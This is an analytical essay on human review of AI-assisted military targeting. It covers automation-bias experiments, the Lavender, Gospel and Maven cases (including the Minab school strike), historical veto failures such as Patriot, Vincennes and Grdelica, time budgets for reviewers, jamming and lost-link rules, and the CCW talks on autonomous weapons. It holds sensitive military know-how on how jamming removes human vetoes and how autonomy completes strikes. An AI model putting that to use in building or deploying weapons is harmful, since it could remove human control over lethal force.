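In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students for both errors in a simulated cockpit. All the students had reliable gauges, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded 59 per cent of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

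*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a 2022 survey that gave a military task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, and cities in China and Russia. Participants saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came at random from an "AI" or a "human analyst" and was right or wrong at random. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI could therefore leave an officer more trusting of it than no introduction would.

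Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey group in 9.0 per cent, but those trials apparently include many in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that in rounds with wrong advice, cadets switched 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey group 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

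They also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more than they follow bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful. They describe the analysis as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to include nearly every easy round with AI advice. There should be about 1,560 such rounds (702 people with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice), and the analysis covers 1,592. If so, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

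The better result for cadets is encouraging, but they were students who volunteered for a little course credit, and the comparison group took the survey three years earlier. The task was also easier than most approvals, because participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, while someone approving a target usually sees the software's answer first. The picture contained the evidence participants needed, but a picture of a substation or an apartment block does not contain the evidence needed to decide whether to strike it.

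Cadets were more willing to switch when the experimenters described the source as thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent for a source still in testing). That is sensible, but a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with an erratic one. Better targeting software would make fewer mistakes, but people would probably catch a smaller share of them.

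Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. Their AI gave a one-line recommendation, whereas a language model can write a persuasive case for a target. According to the literature summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), fluent explanations make such advice seem more credible. A file on a substation could be just as fluent if it left out a hospital that depends on it. The Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents to support targeting, NDTV reported.

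### Lavender and The Gospel

The best-known claim about rushed approval concerns Lavender, a system Israeli forces used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mostly to check that the person was male, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". Lavender reportedly listed up to 37,000 people at one point, and officers knew it was about 90 per cent accurate. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their account.

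Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten people working around the clock could finish in less than a day. If one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking that a target was male could have removed only the women and girls among them.

The army rejects this account and says Lavender is only a database. In a statement printed in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify militants. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm from each strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the report that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the results reflected how much confidence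 commanders required before a strike.

The two accounts are partly compatible, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out. A directive can require an independent examination that busy analysts skip. The army acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a text in the AI Incident Database. An Israeli intelligence officer had told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", The Conversation reported. What analysts did is still disputed, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot settle the question without access to the systems.

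If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, slower reviews might not have changed much. An analyst who carefully confirms that a name meets the required confidence level has followed the procedure, but the commander made the important judgement when setting that level.

The same problem arises with The Gospel, which is more relevant to infrastructure because it proposes buildings as targets rather than people. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system had produced 100 in a day. Abraham reported that the army used The Gospel to destroy apartment complexes, universities and banks to put "civil pressure" on Hamas, according to Democracy Now!. The army says that it attacks only military targets. If Abraham is right, the officers who approved these strikes could have verified every address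 and still approved unlawful attacks. The 20-second figure comes from an account of Lavender and does not apply to The Gospel.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they struck at around 10.45 a.m. on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Death tolls range from more than 150 to 182, and most of the dead were children.

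NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former American officials. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images show walls between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and painted markings for children's games by 2018. Analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

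In *Letter re Minab 7.13.26* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, 25 Democratic senators cited reports that officials had reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". By Cohen's account, somebody with both the authority and a reason to refuse the target approved it anyway.

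AI played some part, but the available evidence does not show that it chose the school. Staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data, to prepare the target list, and the school became a recommended target for the first day. Maven reduced hours of work to minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* quotes the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that people kept the final authority over what to attack.

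Investigators also looked at whether AI models were to blame, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article from March republished by the Oman Observer. The article adds that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets.

The wrong entry in the database could also have misled planners who had no AI. The more plausible criticism of Maven is that it let a small staff approve many targets quickly, and that some of them assumed the data were sound because Maven flagged no problem. That would be an error of omission, like the ones Skitka's students made when they missed events.

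The Pentagon had also largely dismantled a check that might have helped. Its teams for reducing civilian harm map the civilian surroundings of a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Hegseth cut their staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, though the rules did not require them to.

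These findings come mostly from anonymous officials. The investigating officer submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it. Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). On 22 November, the Russian news site 72news.ru reported that there was still no official explanation of what caused the strike. But a UN fact-finding mission publicly found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

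### The embassy in Belgrade

People can make this kind of mistake without any AI. In 1999 the Americans bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade when they meant to bomb an arms agency about 300 metres away. The CIA had proposed the target. Its officers knew the arms agency's street address and estimated its position on a map from house numbers on nearby streets, a method too imprecise for aiming bombs.

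George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that July why the reviews had missed the mistake. Military staff reviewed the target's value and the likely civilian harm, but assumed they had the right location. They also checked lists of places that aircraft must not hit, but those lists had the embassy at its former address. Neither check could therefore have revealed the error. The aircrew hit the building they had been assigned. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

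One intelligence officer correctly suspected that the location was wrong and telephoned the task force in Naples before the attack, but the warning did not lead anyone to stop it, and the officer had no power to do so. By Cohen's account, the commanders at Minab did have that power but set the doubts aside.

### How many minutes for each target?

Suppose ten reviewers are on duty around the clock. That takes at least 30 people in eight-hour shifts, and more than 40 if each works a 40-hour week. Together they provide 240 hours of review a day. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, roughly the number that American forces struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the time for each is:

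240 hours × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

If two people review each target independently, each has 7.2 minutes. Both figures assume that nobody takes a break, attends a briefing or spends longer on a difficult case.

Two short reviews can still be better than one long one. Suppose one reviewer with 14.4 minutes misses 20 per cent of the bad targets. Two reviewers with 7.2 minutes each will together miss fewer if each misses less than about 45 per cent, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20. This calculation holds only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both consult the database that lists a school as a naval base, the second review won't catch the error.

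In fourteen minutes, a reviewer can look at a recent satellite image, and at Minab would probably have noticed a football pitch. Finding out what a substation supplies, how long a hospital's generator would last, or who is in the bunker under a block of flats takes longer. If it takes two hours, ten reviewers on duty around the clock can handle 120 targets a day. Reviewing 1,000 a day would require 83 reviewers on duty at all times, or 167 if each target is reviewed twice.

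Armed forces have instead been reducing the number of people who work on targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that an American corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the targeting performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 were presumably doing work that a computer does better, but some might have known that a building had become a school.

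### What would make approval real

Under a May 2025 draft of the UN text, states should mitigate automation bias, but an army still has to decide how. The evidence is stronger for some measures than for others.

The Minab and Belgrade strikes are strong evidence that a reviewer needs information from outside the file. According to Oman Observer, American intelligence officers are already expected to check older target data against fresh imagery, so a rule alone is not enough. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently. Reviewers could also record their own view before they see the software's output. In a 2021 experiment on a diet-planning task, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that measures of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, though participants liked them less. Putting two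 people at one screen is a poor substitute, since Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made automation errors about as often as individuals did.

**Reviewers need the power and time to refuse a target.** A reviewer should be able to remove a target from the list without a superior's consent, and a target should stay off the list until someone has finished reviewing it. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target lacked that power. Minab shows that the power is not enough when commanders want the list finished. The evidence here comes from cases like these rather than from experiments.

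Approvers could be required to write down why the object is a military objective *now* and what civilian harm they expect. Good evidence for this comes from medicine. In a randomised trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, doctors who had to type a justification for an antibiotic into the patient's record cut inappropriate prescriptions from 23 to 5 per cent. Prescriptions also fell in the control group, from 24 to 13 per cent, so the requirement accounted for about seven percentage points of the drop. Skitka and colleagues similarly found fewer automation errors among students who knew they would have to account for their accuracy. The danger is that officers would paste in a standard sentence or let a language model write one.

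**Recorded refusals** can help show whether reviewers are catching the software's mistakes. If later checks show that 10 per cent of its proposals are wrong and reviewers refuse only 2 per cent, they are approving at least 80 bad targets in every 1,000. But an army that avoids studying its mistakes does not know how many proposals are wrong, so it cannot tell from a low refusal rate whether its reviewers are catching the bad ones. In May, Cooper told the Senate that he knew of only one incident of civilian casualties in more than 13,600 strikes on Iran, but investigations by human rights groups and journalists contradict him, the Miami Herald reported. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike like Minab, according to Cohen.

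A supervisor could plant test files that reviewers ought to refuse, such as one for a former barracks that is now a clinic, and count how many they approve. Airports test baggage screeners this way with X-ray images of weapons. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, searchers missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30 per cent of those that appeared in one image in a hundred. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced the misses. If a reviewer approves 10 of 50 planted files, the true miss rate is probably between 11 and 33 per cent, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. The system would have to make it impossible for a planted file to reach a weapon.

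**Protection for those who refuse.** After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but its director, George Tenet, praised the officer who had raised doubts. In 2025, by contrast, the Defense Intelligence Agency produced an assessment that contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and its director later lost his job, according to Cohen. In civil aviation, American pilots and controllers have filed around two million confidential safety reports since 1976 under a scheme that limits penalties for honest mistakes. This is evidence that people report problems when they are protected, but only indirect evidence that protected officers would refuse more bad targets.

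### Do the checks merely slow the attack?

Reviewers' checks slow strikes, and delay can lead to deaths when the target is a mobile missile launcher. Reviewers will also refuse some lawful targets, and they will refuse more if the checks are stricter.

The objection is much weaker for buildings chosen in advance. The senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the attack on Iran, although the order for a larger assault in late February left staff less time to finish the list. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock for three weeks, they could have spent about five hours on each of 1,000 targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as acting quickly in combat.

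Some targets also need more scrutiny than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are dual-use objects, lie in dense neighbourhoods or have records more than a year old. If two reviewers each spend two hours on each of these, the work takes 400 reviewer-hours. The other 900, mostly radars and launchers on open ground, get five minutes each, which adds 75 reviewer-hours. Ten reviewers could review those 900 in about seven and a half hours and the difficult 100 in another 40. The air force could start striking the radars while the reviewers worked on the power stations.

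A careless officer sorting the list by type of target would have put the school at Minab in the fast group, because the database described it as a naval facility. The age of the record is therefore a better criterion. It is easy to compute, and according to Cohen, the databases at Minab already contained warnings about old records. Software could hold back every target with such a warning until a named officer had looked at a recent image and written down what it showed.

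## Can a strike be halted in time?

If a reviewer approves a target because of an outdated record, someone may still notice the mistake while the weapon is in the air. Under a human veto, the weapon strikes unless that person stops it. To stop it, they need a working radio link, a display that shows which object the weapon has selected, enough time to understand what the display shows, and a command that takes effect before impact. The weapon also has to come down somewhere after they call off the strike, which may be the hardest problem to solve over a city.

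### The time budget

A simple subtraction gives the time a supervisor has left:

time to decide and act = time to impact − link delay − display delay − recognition time

Suppose a drone selects a transformer 40 seconds before impact. The link takes 3 seconds to carry the picture to the supervisor and the command back. The display takes another 5, and the supervisor needs 20 to recognise what the picture shows:

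40 − 3 − 5 − 20 = 12 seconds

In 12 seconds, a supervisor can press a button but does not have time to telephone someone who knows whether a hospital is on the same supply. A diving weapon also needs time to turn away. If it needs 5 seconds to clear the site, the supervisor has only 7 seconds to act.

If one person supervises eight simultaneous attacks and all eight pictures arrive together after the same 8 seconds of link and display delay, 32 of the 40 seconds remain, or 4 for each attack. Recognising one object takes 20 seconds, so the supervisor can examine only one attack properly, and the other seven go ahead by default. Spacing the attacks 25 seconds apart would give the supervisor 20 seconds to recognise each object and 5 to decide, but it would also let the defenders shoot at the drones one by one.

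### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train reached the bridge while the first bomb was in flight. That bomb hit the train, and so did a second one, killing at least ten people. A committee reviewed the attack for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

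The operator was watching a screen about five inches across, centred on the aim point. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the operator noticed the train with less than a second to go and could no longer divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the cockpit video, argued that the operator had much longer. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cites a newspaper report that NATO had shown the video at three times its real speed. A NATO spokesman said analysts sped up tapes to get through them all.

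The committee found that even on Wenz's estimate the operator, in a fast aircraft in combat, probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react. It also thought Wenz was probably wrong to believe that the operator had aimed at the train, because the crosshairs stayed on the bridge.

A wider view of the track might have given the operator more time. A train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour covers about 180 metres in 8 seconds and 900 metres in 40, so a second camera would have needed to show about a kilometre of track to give 40 seconds' warning. Amnesty International argued that the attacking aircraft, or another one, could have checked the line for trains before the first release.

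Lack of time does not explain the second bomb, because the crew circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge knowing that they had hit a train. Clark said the operator believed he still had to accomplish his mission. The train had meanwhile slid forward, and Clark said that smoke and cloud hid the bridge as the bomb approached.

The committee considered the bridge a legitimate military objective. Its members disagreed about whether the second attack involved recklessness but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. Amnesty International concluded that the second attack appeared to violate the duty to cancel or suspend an attack under Article 57. The two conclusions are compatible, since the committee was applying criteria for opening a criminal investigation. Amnesty International has the better argument about the duty itself, because NATO never claimed that it had to destroy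 the bridge at that moment.

An army that sends several drones at one bridge could repeat this mistake faster than a crew can circle back. To prevent that, the later drones would have to wait until someone had seen what the first one hit.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The American Patriot air-defence system has an automatic mode in which it fires unless an operator stops it. This is one of the few human vetoes that an army has tested in war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made only 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of which were the shootdowns of the British Tornado and the American F/A-18. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied the system since the late 1970s.

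The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its equipment had lost power. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry criticised the software's broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and training that taught crews to engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way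 from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture that might have identified the Tornado as friendly.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that crews would get a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18 instead.

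The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to Hawley, the operators may never have known they were engaging a jet. If so, better recognition of the F/A-18 would not have helped them, though doubting the missile track might have.

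An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had readied the launchers, because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley called this hindsight. The officer had not intended to fire, so they would first have had to realise that an attack had begun, during the missile's flight, which probably lasted less than a minute.

The U.S. Senate bill S. 4697 would address this kind of confusion by requiring controls that clearly separate what the operator must do from what the weapon will do, and feedback on the quality of the data the weapon is using. A display reading "automatic: will fire when ready" might have saved the pilot.

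The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war, in which there were nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties. It recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts this is enough, because people are bad at staying alert for rare events. A general described the operators' job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

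### The Vincennes

The captain of the *Vincennes* approved the launch that destroyed the Iranian airliner in 1988, so the case is not an example of a failed veto. It is still unusually good evidence of how people use a few minutes to decide whether to fire, because the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the decision from the ship's data tapes.

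Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds of that, and a general who reviewed the report estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. The fight with the Iranian gunboats took up most of the captain's attention, and one of the ship's guns had jammed.

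The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time, so the captain relied on spoken reports for altitude. The false report that the aircraft was descending came in the last 20 to 30 seconds. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed it on without checking it against the console directly in front of him.

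The inquiry concluded that the captain acted prudently on the information he had, and that no American personnel were to blame. It attributed the errors partly to stress and found that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended looking at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The US military was investigating itself, so the finding on blame is easier to question than the timings.

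The captain had more than 200 seconds, compared with 40 in the earlier example, but the most useful fact was on another screen. In a strike on a substation, the most useful fact would be what the substation supplies, and the officer who knows that may be at another desk.

The airliner's crew had less time to correct the mistake. Only one warning was coded specifically for their flight, and it came about 40 seconds before the missiles hit, according to a report for the UN's civil aviation organisation described in the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*.

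### How jamming removes the veto

A veto depends on a radio signal, which is often weakest near the target. Suppose an operator is ten kilometres from a substation and the defenders have put a jammer beside it. As the drone closes from one kilometre to 100 metres, the jamming signal it receives grows about a hundredfold, while the operator's signal barely changes. A drone flying low may also drop out of the operator's line of sight. The operator may continue to receive video for a while after the drone has stopped receiving commands, and so see an ambulance arrive but be unable to stop the strike.

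Designers can avoid this problem by letting software finish the attack, and Bondar's 2025 figures on last-mile autonomy show a strong incentive to do so. In Ukraine's tests of September 2026, the minimum lock-on distance was 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. Even if the link held, the 8 seconds of link and display delay in the earlier example would leave the operator 10 seconds to notice something new in the picture and react.

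Russia has moved in the same direction with the camera-guided Geran-4 and the drones without antennas that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Ukraine as a place where armies now deploy autonomous weapons. Drones that merely lock on to a target chosen by a person can also strike after the link to the operator has failed.

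Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands and cannot be jammed. The operator can steer or call off the drone until impact unless the fibre breaks, so jamming does not make autonomy inevitable. The spool adds weight and limits most of these drones to a few tens of kilometres, which is enough to reach a substation in a city near the front but not one far behind it.

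### What a weapon should do when the link fails

If a weapon strikes unless someone objects, a broken link has the same effect as consent. Engineers can reverse this by having the supervisor's station send a regular signal and programming the weapon to break off if it receives none for, say, three seconds. But a cheap jammer beside a power station would then stop every such attack on it, including lawful ones. Any rule for lost links has to account for jamming and for where the weapon comes down after it breaks off.

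A weapon that loses contact can **continue** its mission. If a planner has studied and chosen one transformer hall, the weapon will probably still come down where the planner expected, but the facts may have changed since the last contact. If the weapon was still choosing among several substations, nobody will be monitoring its choice.

Surveillance drones commonly fly a pre-set route home when they lose contact. An armed drone returning over a city would carry its explosives back across the same homes. Keeping enough fuel to return also roughly halves a drone's range, so one that can fly 900 kilometres could attack only targets within about 450. Many one-way drones cannot land safely, and a bomb has no engine to bring it back. Interference with satellite navigation can also send a returning drone to the wrong place.

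The CCW's amended protocol on mines distinguishes three mechanisms. Self-destruction destroys the munition, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation also makes it inoperable, but by using up an essential part, such as a battery. The ICRC would require one of the first two where nobody can intervene. Any of the three is an improvement for a mine lying in a field, but a drone above a city will still fall on something, whichever mechanism it uses.

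Debris from a drone that breaks up at a height of 500 metres while flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes about ten seconds to reach the ground. Ignoring air resistance, it could land up to 500 metres further along the drone's path. If the warhead explodes in the air, it throws fragments over the streets below. If the drone disarms its warhead instead, it may still crash through a roof, and bomb-disposal teams have to find the explosives. In March 2022 a Soviet-made Tu-141 drone flew from Ukraine across Romania and Hungary and crashed near student housing in Zagreb. It killed nobody, but Croatian investigators said it had been carrying a bomb.

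One rule lets a weapon attack only what a person has already selected. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required this of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft, and S. 4697 would extend it to autonomous ones. If the operator selected one transformer hall, the rule allows the weapon to continue. The rule would protect people in a city much better if the operator had to select an individual object that someone had studied, and if the selection expired after a fixed time. The bill apparently allows the operator to select a whole type of target.

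None of these rules is right for the whole flight. Before the drone reaches the city, self-destruction over open ground is usually safest. Close to the target, diverting the drone may endanger more people than letting it hit the chosen transformer hall. A planner could therefore draw a line across the last open ground before the city. The drone would come down there unless it had fresh confirmation, in which case it would continue to its target even if jamming then cut the link.

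If the target is ten kilometres beyond the line, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour reaches it in 200 seconds. An air-defence unit that moves once a day on average, as assumed earlier, has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of leaving in that time and so ending the substation's military use. But a train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour covers more than four kilometres in 200 seconds. Confirmation at the edge of the city is therefore recent enough to establish what a substation supplies, but comes far too early to establish who will be on a bridge when the drone arrives.

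### Is a late veto easier for a fixed target?

It is easier to give a supervisor the necessary time and communication link when the target is fixed infrastructure. The army knows where the weapon is going, so it can arrange a relay aircraft or a satellite link along the route and place a second camera to watch the site. A supervisor who has studied pictures of the transformer hall might need 5 seconds to recognise it instead of 20, which would raise the time to decide in the first example from 12 seconds to 27. The supervisor also knows roughly when the weapon will arrive, so they can rest beforehand and be watching when it does, which avoids much of the boredom that Hawley describes.

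The most important warning may also come long before the final approach. A headquarters can learn that an air-defence unit has left a substation, or that a database entry is out of date, while the weapon is still hundreds of kilometres away and beyond the reach of jammers around the target. Newer Tomahawk missiles can receive a new target in flight by satellite. One launched from 500 kilometres away takes about half an hour to arrive, so an attack like the one on the school in Minab could leave time for a veto if someone is still checking the target file after launch.

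A supervisor has less time to halt a strike on a mobile target, such as a missile launcher, and the weapon may find the target somewhere the link does not reach. But if the launcher is in open country and the link holds, the supervisor can usually steer the weapon into an empty field. Some drone crews already choose such a spot before firing a guided missile, in case civilians appear while it is in flight.

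In a city, the nearest safe place to divert a weapon may be a river or a sports ground, or there may be none. Options are fewest for the heavy bombs that air forces use against bunkers. In its last few seconds, a 2,000-pound bomb can reach only places close to its aim point, and even with its fuze switched off it would smash through several floors of a neighbouring building. If planners cannot find an empty place within its reach, a veto is useful only before the aircraft releases the bomb.

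## The negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Each army currently decides for itself whether a weapon needs a working veto. Since 2013 states have tried to agree on common rules under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In September 2026 they agreed for the first time on a detailed text about autonomous weapons. In November they met to decide whether to turn it into a treaty, but could not agree to do so.

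### How the convention works

The convention is a framework, and its rules on particular weapons are in five attached protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Each protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

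A single state can block a proposal because the parties decide by consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian as saying that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is nearly right, though the parties did adopt a protocol in 2003 that mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

Under Article 8, a conference on a new protocol must be held if a majority of the parties, and at least 18, want one, as a former member of the US delegation explains in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text then under discussion, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols the same way states adopted the convention itself,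 by consensus, so opponents could attend and block the result.

### From the 2013 mandate to a single text

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following year. After three such meetings they created the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 the Group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles do not specify what a person has to do before a strike.

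The parties hold a review conference every five years. At the one in December 2021, most of them wanted to open treaty negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking them. An American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct won little support. The parties settled for ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

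Until November 2023, the Group worked on yearly mandates. Anything that had not won consensus by the end of a year's meetings was dropped, and delegates began again the next year. That month the parties gave the Group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed supporters of a treaty to regard the elements as draft clauses and opponents to regard them as material for a declaration. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept one rolling text and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings.

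### The last hours of drafting

The Group adopted the set of elements on 4 September 2026, in a final report that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to the next day, Saturday. On the evening of 4 September, the chair had proposed stopping the clock, a custom that lets a meeting continue under the same date.

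Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* summarises a Washington Post report based on documents and interviews with three people familiar with the talks. According to the report, American and Russian delegates worked for about 15 hours in closed session and removed from the text a requirement that autonomous weapons operate predictably and reliably, a clause on ethical considerations, and a provision that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. Austria told a preparatory meeting the next week that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The earlier drafts are therefore a good guide to the structure of the adopted text, but not proof of its wording.

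### A definition by capability

In its draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) defined these systems to cover weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The definition included weapons that only damage or destroy objects. This matters for infrastructure because the word "lethal" might otherwise have excluded a drone built to destroy electrical transformers.

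On the last day, the chair put on record an understanding of the definition, which no delegation disputed. According to the machine-generated United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, so whether it covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. The Group had considered definitions based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. A manufacturer whose drone can pick out transformers by itself therefore could not avoid the definition by selling it as a reconnaissance aircraft or a lock-on weapon.

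The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which is used to exclude weapons whose targets people have chosen from the definition. For the exclusion to apply, the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the weapon determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon still meets the definition. US Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction.

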